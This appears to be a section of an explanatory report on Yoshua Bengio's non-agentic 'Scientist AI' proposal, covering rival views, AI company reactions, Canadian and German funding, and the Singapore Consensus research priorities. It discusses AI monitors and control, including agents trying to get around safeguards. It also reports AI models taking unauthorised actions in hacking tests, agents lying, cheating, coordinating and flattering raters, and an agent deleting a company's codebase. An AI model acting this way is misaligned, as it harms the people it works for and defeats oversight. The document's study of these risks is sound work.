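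*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), published four months before the full Scientist AI paper, criticized the "entente" strategy, in which a group of democracies races to build powerful AI before China does. Tegmark argued that both sides would lose such a race because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He proposed going "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defined as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show that it was safe, much as a new drug must wait for regulatory approval. For the most dangerous systems, the restriction would cover development as well as sale.

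Tegmark's definition of a tool is much wider than Bengio's idea of a non-agentic system. Tegmark counts self-driving cars and current military AI as tools, but on Bengio's account a self-driving car is an agent because it chooses its actions to reach a destination. Tegmark cares whether people can control the car, and he is impatient with debates about whether machines really have goals. He writes that someone running from a heat-seeking missile does not care about that question.

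One reader of the essay thought that the dispute with the entente's supporters depended instead on whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. People who fear authoritarian rule more will be reluctant to slow down, and a design that only prevents loss of control gives them no reason to change their minds. Bengio also takes the danger of authoritarian rule seriously, which is partly why he wants international agreements as well as a technical solution.

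Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, he argues that nobody should build a system high in all three until it is guaranteed to be safe. Systems high in only one worry him least, and those high in two need major efforts to manage. He counts the Go program AlphaGo among the least worrying because it is narrow and easy to control, although by Bengio's definition it is goal-directed, like a chess program.

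Scientist AI would be general and highly intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre explicitly allows for such systems, which he calls passive "oracles". He adds in a note that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Forum readers raised the same objection against Bengio in 2023. As remedies, Aguirre suggests training systems with a limited ability to plan ahead, or building an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. The second is much like LawZero's proposed rule that the public may ask only about facts.

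Bengio, Tegmark and Aguirre differ most over what should come next. Bengio wants to use Scientist AI for research on superintelligence, and he now plans to build an agent on top of it. Tegmark would accept waiting another couple of decades for AGI. Aguirre would limit the computing power that goes into AI models, and a limit low enough to prevent superintelligence would presumably apply to a very large Scientist AI as well. This would weaken Scientist AI as a guardrail less than one might expect, because the agents it has to match would be smaller too.

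### The demand for a number

Tegmark and Aguirre want safety guarantees expressed as numbers. Tegmark cites the failure rate of jet engines, below 0.0001% per hour, and the risk of a reactor meltdown, below 0.0001% per year. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability plus a reason to believe it. In Davos, Bengio accepted the comparison with nuclear power and said that society has to set the threshold according to how severe the harm would be.

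LawZero's 2026 theorem gives a reason to expect that training won't produce a dangerous Predictor, but it doesn't give a probability. Suppose a regulator allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome. If training could raise the share of dangerous networks by a factor of up to 1,000 (the theorem's C), the share among comparable random networks (its R) could be at most one in a billion. Researchers would need to train about three billion networks and find none dangerous to establish that with 95% confidence by testing alone. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from better theory. Until it does, a regulator who applied Tegmark's standard strictly might have to hold back a full-scale Scientist AI along with the agents it was meant to replace.

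### Why supporters want it built

Bengio (2025) argued for precaution in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, saying that people should hold back when a possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. He compared AI with proposals to cool the planet by altering the atmosphere, which scientists avoid because their models are not good enough to ensure that it would help. Aguirre makes a similar argument for delay. He accepts that slower progress on cures for diseases would be a real loss, but argues that if safe AGI is possible, almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a disaster might be permanent. People who would die of those diseases in the meantime would miss those benefits. His argument also supports restricting agents whether or not Scientist AI works.

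Another argument for the guardrail is that it hedges against the failure of existing safety methods. In the same talk, Bengio compared an AI monitor to a prison guard. Companies already use monitors, but he thinks they are too weak to contain very capable agents for long. If a company instead used its most advanced agent as the monitor, that monitor might be deceptive too. This reasoning supports spending some money on a different kind of monitor, even if its chance of success is modest. How much to spend depends on whether the new monitor would fail in different ways from the agents. A fine-tuned language model might fail in the same ways.

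Supporters also want something positive to offer alongside calls for restraint. Bengio told Booth that it is a false choice to say people need agents to get the rewards of AI, and Ardern used almost the same words about progress and safety. Aguirre writes that medicine needs better tools for the researchers it already has, rather than a data centre full of digital geniuses. A campaign that promises faster research is probably easier to support than one that only asks companies to stop. Tegmark's version of this promise is less risky than Bengio's because several of Tegmark's examples, such as the AI behind a recent Nobel Prize, already exist. If Scientist AI failed, Tegmark could still recommend those tools, but Bengio would lose his main technical answer and have to rely on the regulation he already says is needed as well.

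## What AI companies and accelerationists have said and done

The companies that build the leading agents could do more for Scientist AI than any of these supporters, because they have the computing power to train it at full scale and they run the agents it would monitor. But no leader or safety researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft is known to have publicly assessed the proposal, and none of these companies is known to have joined a trial or partnership.

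NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, which is the closest thing to industry support the proposal has received. NVIDIA sells chips to developers of every kind, so its donation does not show that any of them wants to use the method.

The only evidence of what the companies think of Scientist AI comes from Bengio's accounts of private conversations and from the companies' behaviour. Their behaviour is weaker evidence, because a company that slows its own training shows that it takes the danger seriously, but not what it thinks of Bengio's proposal.

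### Products with similar names

Two products sound like versions of Bengio's idea but are not, because they pursue a research goal that a person gives them, which makes them agents in his sense. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of cooperating agents, built on Gemini models, that propose and refine research hypotheses. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposes experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and drafts a paper on the results. Bengio added to the confusion by calling his own 2023 sketch *AI Scientists*.

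In Yoshua Bengio's proposal, "scientist" refers more to how the AI is trained than to the job it does. In the abstract of his talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations, he wrote of AIs "trained in the spirit of scientific explanation rather than goal-seeking". A company that had adopted the idea would therefore have changed how it labels its training data and scores a model's predictions.

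AI companies already use AI monitors, but this isn't evidence that they have adopted Scientist AI, because the monitors aren't trained with the method Bengio proposes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies have two kinds. One is a full-scale language model. The other is a small network that learns from labelled examples to predict particular harms, and he accepted that this is "in a way" a predictor.

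The names "Scientist AI" and "AI scientist" may become harder to tell apart if LawZero builds the agentic version that Bengio now plans. LawZero will then also have an AI scientist that acts, and it will differ from companies' products only in how it is trained.

### Bengio's explanation

In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he had spoken with leaders at the major AI companies and that many shared his concerns. But he said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI.

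He gave a fuller explanation in the April interview with 80,000 Hours. He did not think the companies really understood his work, but said in their defence that he had not yet published the mathematics. From talking to people inside the leading companies, he had also concluded that they were too absorbed in short-term survival to consider a different approach, and put all their attention into small changes to the current one. He said they had the money to try his approach, and he did not accuse them of bad will.

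LawZero's decision to start with the guardrail makes sense if the problem is that companies have given the proposal little attention. Bengio thinks they are much more likely to adopt the guardrail than the full design, because they could add it to the systems they already run.

He also suspected some groupthink. People want to feel good about their work, he said, so those who build AI will tend to be too optimistic about controlling it. He said the same bias had kept him from taking the risks seriously before 2023. Wiblin was wary of this kind of argument. He finds it frustrating when people attribute his own worries to reading too much science fiction, and he doubted that such explanations would persuade the other side. He had also noticed that many people with no financial stake in AI see no serious problem. Groupthink at AI companies wouldn't show that Scientist AI is a good idea, because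 it could lead them to ignore bad ideas too.

No company is known to have confirmed or disputed Bengio's account. He has an interest in an explanation that does not count against his method, although he admitted that his own delay in publishing was part of the problem.

### What the lack of investment shows

Wiblin countered that if Scientist AI produced more capable models, companies would be putting money and people into it. He then suggested that a leading company might hold back because, if it moved 20% of its staff to the project and the project failed, it would fall behind its main competitor. A company that was already behind would risk less, and might leap ahead if the method worked.

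Some invented figures show how large this difference could be. Suppose each company cares only about its chance of having the best model in two years.

| | Keeps to the current method | Moves staff, new method fails | Moves staff, new method works | Chance of success that justifies the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 50% | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| Lagging company | 5% | 4% | 50% | About 2% |

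If a leading company and a lagging one both gave the method a 10% chance of working, only the lagging one would be right to try it. The leaders' lack of interest is therefore consistent with the method being well worth testing, even though it probably won't work. A lack of interest among lagging companies is stronger evidence against the method, provided that they know about it and can afford to try it.

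They may also hesitate because LawZero publishes its research. If a company spent billions of dollars proving that the method works at full scale, richer rivals might soon copy it. That would lower the laggard's 50% in the table and raise the chance of success the laggard would need.

Bengio called Wiblin's suggestion plausible, but neither named a company that might make that bet. Bengio preferred a coalition of governments that would fund advanced AI and share control of it. Wiblin thought similar reasoning applied there, since countries such as Canada, the UK and Australia would struggle to beat the leading companies with those companies' own methods, but might have a chance with one the companies were neglecting.

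Wiblin's counterargument also concerns only capability. Bengio regards safety as a public good, and a company that lowers the risk of a global disaster cannot charge everyone who benefits. Companies might therefore neglect a method that was much safer than theirs but no more capable. Bengio expects most of them to adopt a method that was both safer and more capable. Wiblin added that this would depend on the cost.

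### Since the mathematics came out

LawZero published its formal safety case in July 2026, so AI companies can now examine the mathematics. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented the work as a way to watch, judge and block "the models you're already running", which is how a product for business customers might be described. There is no known response from the companies that make those models.

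The companies' silence since July is a slightly worse sign for the proposal than their earlier silence, because one of Bengio's explanations for it no longer applies. It is only slightly worse because the paper reports no experiments and its guarantee does not cover agents, which the companies most want to sell. Company researchers may also have studied the paper without commenting publicly.

### How the companies responded to the danger

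During 2026, the companies had new reasons to consider a different design. In tests of their hacking abilities, some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions that caused, or could have caused, real harm. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps, partly because of the letter, to pause training while they investigated the incidents. Both were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

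On 11 September, Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that this behaviour results from how companies train their models. He again blamed training models to imitate human text and then rewarding them. A model can earn approval from the people who rate its answers by flattering or deceiving them, without doing what they want. Agents with overlapping goals also benefit from cooperating. Bengio expected the behaviour to worsen as models became more capable, unless developers changed the principles of training. He called for effective governance and "a different training framework".

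Some people inside the companies agree that current methods have not solved the problem. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, his former colleague Evan Hubinger responded that the company was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten.

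Hubinger's view is informative because he knows the ideas behind Scientist AI well. He is a senior safety researcher at Anthropic and was the lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the 2023 work on using models that only predict. He accepts that there is a gap, but this does not mean he thinks Bengio can fill it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his own response in two essays. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he presented the November essay as a sequel to one from September, in which he had called for AI development to slow down. In September he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

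*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors), and pacing the frontier. None of the five is a call for non-agentic AI or any other change of design. The speed limits overlap with Bengio's earlier request, made in April, that companies not let untrusted AI systems design the next generation. But a company could respect the limits and still build agents in the usual way.

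Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices, such as training models carefully, looking inside them, and holding them back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and doubts that Anthropic's standards are anywhere near high enough. If Amodei is right, the companies have little need for Scientist AI. Bengio thinks that the training recipe itself gives models hidden goals, so a company could follow it carefully and still end up with a dangerous agent.

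Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also thought Amodei too optimistic, but he mainly called for more time. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. He called the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Such a slowdown would help LawZero, whatever the companies thought of its method.

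Amodei announced a much shorter pause. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of the year or two of engineering that Bengio said LawZero needed.

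The delay also tests his claim that competition leaves the companies no attention to spare. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic gave up six weeks and reassigned researchers. It could evidently find time for safety when it thought the matter urgent enough, and it chose to use that time to improve its own models. Competition probably still explains part of the lack of interest in Scientist AI, but Anthropic may also have more faith in its own approach.

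### The appeal to leave

Bengio (2026) published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in the newsletter Transformer on 8 October. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. A week earlier he had briefed the United Nations Security Council on the recent incidents. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given speeches there that he considered very similar to his own. He wrote that the heads of the big companies had often spoken about the risk but had not done enough to address it.

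He said he was not judging those who stayed, and accepted that they had more information and resources than outsiders. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to release. He rejected the argument that each company must develop the technology first because only it can be trusted with it. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening, so they kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

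Bengio also used the letter to recruit. He wrote that LawZero had new funding from the governments of Canada and Germany, but that it and similar groups lacked "time, and people like you". An experienced researcher could make a large difference at such a small organisation.

The appeal could work against the plan he described in April, which was to give the companies enough evidence to get their attention. If the staff who worry most about safety leave, fewer people inside will read that evidence and argue for a trial of the guardrail. Bengio might reply that these staff have been there for years without changing the companies' direction. Their departure would also matter less if governments paid for a full-scale Scientist AI, because LawZero would then depend less on the companies.

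Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Researchers who chose LawZero for its training method could influence Anthropic in the same way. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think their new employer wants to hear, which would give the other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

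Neither the companies nor their staff are known to have replied publicly to the letter. Coxon resigned about a month before it, so the resignation was not a response. The number of experienced researchers who move to LawZero would measure the letter's effect better than public replies, since people thinking of leaving an employer have good reason to keep quiet.

### Accelerationists and sceptics

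There is no known comment on Scientist AI from two accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and with few restrictions: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. Nor is there one from Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI risk who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio.

While LeCun was at Meta, someone on the social network Threads asked him whether Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a "doomer", meaning someone who warns that AI could cause catastrophe. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that LeCun said yes, but added that Amodei kept working on artificial general intelligence anyway. LeCun could think of only two explanations, that Amodei was dishonest or morally corrupt, or that he had a "huge superiority complex". This attack on Amodei's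 motives has no bearing on whether an AI can predict without having goals.

Sceptics who think that loss of control is impossible or very distant may have little reason to examine the design, because they see no need for even an effective safeguard. Bengio took a similar view in 2019. He told 80,000 Hours that he had hidden behind the belief that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before the danger arrived. He had read some of the safety literature by then, but it had not changed what he worked on.

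An accelerationist could support part of the plan. Bengio says Scientist AI would speed up research and might be more capable than current models, and nobody has to slow down to build it. The conflict is over the regulation and international agreements he wants alongside it. It is unclear from their general views on AI risk whether Andreessen, Sacks and LeCun would oppose those measures but welcome the research, or regard the whole project as a waste of money.

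## Funding decisions by foundations and governments

Private foundations and two governments have funded work on Scientist AI, but no leading AI developer is known to have done so. Funding is stronger evidence of support than a signature, because the funder could have spent the money on something else. Still, a funder may care more about the jobs, computers or alliances that come with a project than about the idea behind it.

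### The first US$35 million

LawZero started in June 2025 with about US$30 million in donations. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that by 25 August it had raised more than US$35 million and won a grant from the Gates Foundation. The total was still about US$35 million in April 2026, when Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours. Unless that figure was out of date, private donors had added very little in those eight months.

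The Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were among the first donors. The two organizations had funded research on AI risk for years, and Tallinn had helped found the Future of Life Institute. All three already shared much of Bengio's concern, so their grants mainly show that they thought his project was worth trying alongside others. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation also gave money, but it manages funds for many donors, so its name alone doesn't identify who decided to make the gift.

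The Gates Foundation is a more surprising supporter, because it works mostly on poverty and health. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, has said that the foundation will use AI for those purposes and wants low-income countries to help design the technology. The grant pays for new benchmarks and algorithms to help develop Scientist AI. Benchmarks for honesty, for instance, would be useful even if the design failed, so the foundation could reasonably have made the grant without much confidence in the whole plan.

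LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant. Its total funding had grown by just over US$5 million since the launch, so the grant cannot be much larger than that unless LawZero had not yet counted all of it.

### From a declaration to a commitment

Public money followed in three steps. The first was a joint declaration of intent on AI, which Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, signed at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) is mostly about data centres, commercial research, skills and dependence on foreign technology. It reports in one paragraph that the ministers discussed working with organisations that develop "safe-by-design" AI, and that the declaration identifies LawZero's work as a "potential area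 for future cooperation".

That wording contained no commitments. The German technology site heise covered the agreement in some detail in *Bridging the Atlantic* but did not mention LawZero.

Five days later, Solomon announced at an event in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that LawZero was starting a fundraising campaign to grow to more than 200 staff. It could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total. The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety* summarizes a Globe and Mail report in which an unnamed source said the two sides were discussing more than C$100 million. LawZero then had about 30 employees and expected to spend most of any new money on computing power and researchers.

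Canada and Germany made a firm offer of up to C$300 million combined on 16 September 2026 at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal where Germany was the guest country. At C$1.40 to the US dollar, that is about US$214 million, or six times the total LawZero was known to have raised from private donors.

### What the two governments promised

LawZero (2026) announced "a commitment of up to $300M", so it could receive less than that. Some press coverage reported that LawZero had secured the full amount, including Riehl (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

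Yoon (2026) reported in CBC's *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* that Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. AFP treated these as equal halves in *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, published in UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE. It also reported that, according to the digital ministry in Berlin, the German half will go to research and development at LawZero's new German site.

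LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin, hire more researchers, and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Riehl reported that LawZero wanted the computing power to pursue its research on a large scale, and wanted to keep its most important equipment and expertise in Canada.

AFP did not report a payment period or any targets that LawZero has to meet. The period would greatly affect how much LawZero could spend on computers. If LawZero had 200 staff, each costing C$250,000 a year including salary, office space and travel, it would spend C$50 million a year on staff. Receiving the full C$300 million over three years would provide C$100 million a year, leaving C$50 million a year for computers. Spread over ten years, the award would provide C$30 million a year, which would not cover the staff.

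The award is too small, on any schedule, to train a full-scale Scientist AI, which Bengio expects to cost billions of US dollars. It could pay for the planned experiments on small models and for a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model. By comparison, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have pledged US$2.4 billion in AI credits to a single US government science programme, about 11 times LawZero's maximum award (Constantin, 2026, *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*).

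### Sovereignty and safety

Solomon has cited both safety and national capacity as reasons for supporting LawZero. In February he said that safety research "cannot be an afterthought" and had to develop alongside AI's abilities, and that Canada needed its own infrastructure for it. In September he described Scientist AI as "homegrown innovation" that strengthens "Canada's sovereign AI capacity", and said the investment would ensure that the next generation of AI was safe, responsible and built "on Canadian terms".

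At the conference, Solomon called for AI that serves people. He argued that no country could take on such a project alone, and said Canada and Germany were forming an alliance to develop AI with their own values. These remarks don't depend on how the Predictor works, and a minister could say the same about a language model from any Canadian company that took safety seriously.

Wildberger came closer to the technical idea, calling the approach novel and an alternative to autonomous AI agents that people might be unable to control. This is a reason to prefer Scientist AI to another Canadian or German AI project, because it concerns what makes the design unusual. However, his description fits the February 2025 proposal better than Bengio's current plans, which include an agent built on the Predictor. Riehl described the project as "an AI babysitter for other AIs", which refers to the guardrail.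 If the guardrail worked but every company kept building agents, LawZero would have succeeded by Riehl's description but not entirely by Wildberger's.

The German ministry's written statement is less informative because its wording is probably not a separate judgement of the design. It described the aim as a fundamentally new form of advanced AI, designed to be trustworthy, safe and capable. LawZero's announcement of the same day also promised "a fundamentally new form of advanced" AI. The two probably prepared their texts together, as funders and recipients usually do.

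The award was also politically attractive, because a joint project led by a famous Canadian scientist suited Canada and Germany's efforts to work more closely together. In February, Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S* presented the declaration as part of Ottawa's effort to strengthen ties outside the United States. heise described a common front of "Middle Powers" in response to the Trump administration's technology policy. The Bundesregierung's *Canada-Germany Joint Statement* later announced that the two countries' leaders, Mark Carney and Friedrich Merz, had opened negotiations on a broader partnership in security, technology and other fields.

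The timing of the announcement also helped, because it came within weeks of public warnings from AI researchers that the technology could kill everyone. On the day of the announcement, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the leading AI companies to discuss slowing down, an idea that President Trump opposed. By funding LawZero, Canada and Germany could respond to the warnings without restricting any company or waiting for the US government to agree.

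### How far the money endorses the design

Canada had backed domestic AI before, mostly for reasons other than safety. In March 2025 the government finalised an investment of up to C$240 million in a computing project by Cohere, a commercial developer of language models (Government of Canada, 2025). A C$2.4 billion package in 2024 included C$50 million for a national AI safety institute, according to Evertiq's *Canada commits CAD 2.4bn to grow its AI sector*. Ottawa evidently takes LawZero seriously, since Canada's share of its award is three times the institute's budget. That share is still a little under two-thirds of the maximum for Cohere's project, whose main product was computing capacity.

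The order of events also suggests that the ministers did not require proof before deciding. The table lists each funding step alongside the main work LawZero or Bengio had presented by then.

| Date | Funding step | Work on the design by that date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About US$30 million from donors | Research plan of February 2025; risk bounds of 2024 |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation grant; total above US$35 million | No major addition |
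| February 2026 | Joint declaration; Ottawa's letter of intent | Bengio's talk on a safety case, October 2025 |
| September 2026 | Commitment of up to C$300 million | Training method of March 2026; safety theorem of July 2026 |

The Canadian government signed its letter of intent five months before the theorem came out, and two months before Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agentic version would be the next stage. By September, officials could have studied the theorem, but there were still no known results from a trained Predictor. Neither government is known to have published a technical assessment of the design. Officials may have taken private advice, and Bengio's scientific reputation probably influenced them a good deal.

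A funder can justify supporting a project without believing that it will probably succeed. As an invented example, suppose Canada would gain C$10 billion from a working Scientist AI and nothing from a failed one. Spending C$150 million would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by at least 1.5 percentage points. If the computers, trained researchers and German partnership were worth C$120 million to Canada whether or not the design worked, only the remaining C$30 million would depend on the design, and an increase of 0.3 points would be enough. The award is therefore compatible with both strong confidence and considerable doubt.

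The same reasoning applies to Germany's contribution, which pays for work inside the country. A gift of €100 million for LawZero to spend entirely in Montreal would have been better evidence that the German government believed in the method, because the government would have gained less from it in other ways. But Germany had plenty of ways to support AI research at home without involving a Canadian nonprofit, so its choice of LawZero shows at least some interest in Bengio or his approach.

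In October the German government answered questions from members of parliament about AI and security. mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* (2026) lists the measures the government named, which included expanding the new German AI safety institute, developing common standards and tests, and spending up to €250 million on a framework contract for secure AI platform services. LawZero is not on the list. This suggests that the government treats LawZero as a research project and does not yet rely on it for protection, but the evidence is weak because the questions were largely about cyberattacks and software for federal agencies.

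### Will it work?

In a CBC headline on the day of the announcement, Yoon asked the obvious question, which LawZero cannot answer yet. Going by its plans, LawZero could reply that the money will help answer it by paying for the planned tests on small models. That is a good argument for a first payment, but a weaker one for the whole C$300 million unless the later payments depend on what the experiments find.

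The governments will also find it hard to judge progress if they measure the wrong things. Within two years LawZero could have a busy Berlin office, 200 staff and a working computer cluster in Canada. These would all count as successes for sovereign capacity, even if the Predictor were less capable than an ordinary model of the same size, or no more honest. Comparing the two models on questions that LawZero did not choose would be a much better test of whether the safety money had been well spent.

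The morning after the award, Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary at the German digital ministry, told the Berlin broadcaster rbb that there was no one simple solution to the dangers of AI. He said that if a superintelligence in the United States took over the internet, no European law could stop it (rbb, *Bundesdigitalministerium*). He added that Wildberger had pushed hard for international monitoring.

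The difficulty Jarzombek described with laws also affects LawZero. A guardrail developed in Montreal and Berlin offers little protection from an American agent unless the American company installs it. For Scientist AI to prevent a disaster, foreign companies have to adopt it, their governments have to require it, or Canada and its partners have to build systems strong enough to defend against other people's agents. The C$300 million award is far too small for the last of these, so it makes most sense as a way to produce evidence that could persuade companies and larger governments.

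This creates some tension with the language of sovereignty. If Canada and Germany treated the results as a national advantage and did not share them abroad, the companies building the most dangerous agents would be less likely to use them. LawZero publishes its research, and nothing known about the award requires it to stop. But Solomon's phrase "on Canadian terms" leaves open what those terms would be if the method proved commercially valuable.

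Government funding is also in tension with LawZero's independence, since LawZero is a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure. If it receives the full award and has raised no other money since April, the two governments will have supplied about 86% of its funding, or about 43% each. Its managers would then have a strong reason to avoid offending ministers in either government, even if neither ever threatened to withdraw its share.

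Bengio can reply that he wanted governments involved. Two democracies that contribute equal amounts are a small version of the coalition he hopes for, and neither can direct LawZero's work as easily as a sole funder could. But splitting the funding protects LawZero less when both governments want the same thing, and in September both wanted to show that they could develop advanced AI without the United States.

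AISI Deutschland, Germany's AI safety and security institute, could help answer CBC's question. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (invest-in.berlin, 2026) reports that it opened in Berlin, shortly before the award. The government wants it to evaluate powerful AI systems independently. It could test LawZero's first guardrail against agents that try to get around it, and publish both failures and successes. Since the digital ministry helped set up the institute and is also paying for LawZero's German site, outside researchers would need to be able to repeat the tests.

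## How international reports, research agendas and surveys treat the proposal

Canada and Germany have paid for research on Scientist AI, but no government is known to have required anyone to use it. Nobody could comply with such a rule yet, because the system does not exist. The Canadian and German declaration of February 2026 mentioned LawZero's work only as a possible area for cooperation. A United Nations University blog post described the design and recommended non-agentic systems, but it does not commit the UN or its members to anything.

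The Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical research on AI safety, goes further than the declaration and has many more contributors than the blog post. Both of its editions, published a little over a year apart, describe Scientist AI by name, but the proposal's place on the research agenda changed between them.

### Forty-four words in 2025

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April that year. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including officials, academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all speaking for themselves rather than their employers. The document covers ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control systems once they are running, but it does not cover policy.

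Scientist AI appears in the chapter on control, under the heading "Non-agentic AI systems as guardrails". The passage explains that agents pose major additional risks and that a non-agentic system could check their proposed actions and block them if necessary. Two sentences on Scientist AI follow, totaling 44 words in a text of about 30 pages. One describes the February 2025 paper's guardrail, which estimates the probability that an action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety rules. The other states that certain approaches "could guarantee" the detection of unsafe actions, with numerical limits on the error.

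That second sentence overstates the 2024 result, which holds only if the system considers the true theory and is cautious enough not to discard it. A guardrail can also satisfy the result by blocking almost everything, which most people would not call detecting unsafe actions. In their chapter on development, the contributors write that quantitative methods cannot yet give strong assurances about the most advanced systems, so an official who read only the passage on guardrails would get a more hopeful picture.

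The passage also omits Bengio's condition that the guardrail be at least as capable as the agent. The condition would have fit well in the chapter's introduction, which cites Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems. The law holds that a controller must generally be at least as complex as whatever it controls to guarantee safety. This supports Bengio's condition but also shows why the guardrail would be expensive.

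The same heading includes "AI control", a line of research on monitoring a model that may be trying to get around its safeguards. In one version, a weaker model that developers trust monitors a stronger one that they don't. Researchers can build this from existing models, so it competes directly with Scientist AI for anyone who needs a guardrail soon.

The 2025 edition's chapter on development also discussed AI without agency, in a subsection based on Aguirre's three dimensions of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The contributors suggested research on reducing each one. For autonomy, they proposed techniques for training AI that lacks agency, which they called "minimally-agentic systems". They did not name Scientist AI there, although this description fits Bengio's training method better than the passage on guardrails does. In the next subsection, on guaranteed safety by design, they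 called for verifiable models of how an AI affects its environment.

### What changed in 2026

The second conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appeared that July. In its passage on Scientist AI, the contributors inserted "it is possible that" before the description of the guardrail and removed the word "major" from the statement about the additional risks of agents. They left the sentence about guarantees unchanged. The passage still cites the February 2025 paper, although Fornasiere and colleagues had published the new training method two months before the conference.

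| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | It could check an agent's actions | "It is possible that" it could do so |
| AI trained to lack agency | A research direction of its own | Replaced by ways of confining agents |
| Safety by design | A way to build systems, with "guaranteed" in the heading | A way to verify systems, not yet practical for the most advanced ones |
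| Summary for policymakers | None | Lists non-agentic guardrails as a priority |

The second row matters most for Bengio's original proposal. The new edition replaces the 2025 edition's minimally-agentic systems with sandboxing, which limits what an agent can do to the outside world (its affordances) but does not change its goals. The new edition gives the example of an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Bengio's group treated restricting affordances as only a second safeguard.

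The likely reason is that agents had become common. The contributors describe a sharp rise in their use during 2025, and they added a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks. These include giving an agent only the access it needs, making sure people can interrupt it, and keeping a human in charge. The principles don't include building something other than an agent. A Scientist AI guardrail could perhaps help with the runtime assurance principle, which concerns agents already running.

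The same edition gave non-agentic guardrails more prominence. Its new summary for policymakers sets out the research that experts consider most urgent in seven areas, and one of the six priorities under loss of control is "using non-agentic AI systems as safer guardrails for agents". The summary does not name Scientist AI, but it refers to the section that does. Scientist AI is now the only example given there, because the work on AI control no longer appears under the same heading.

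This is the closest any known international document has come to recommending the proposal. It recommends research but does not suggest that anyone adopt the result. The contributors acknowledge in their conclusion that they do not all agree on how to rank the priorities.

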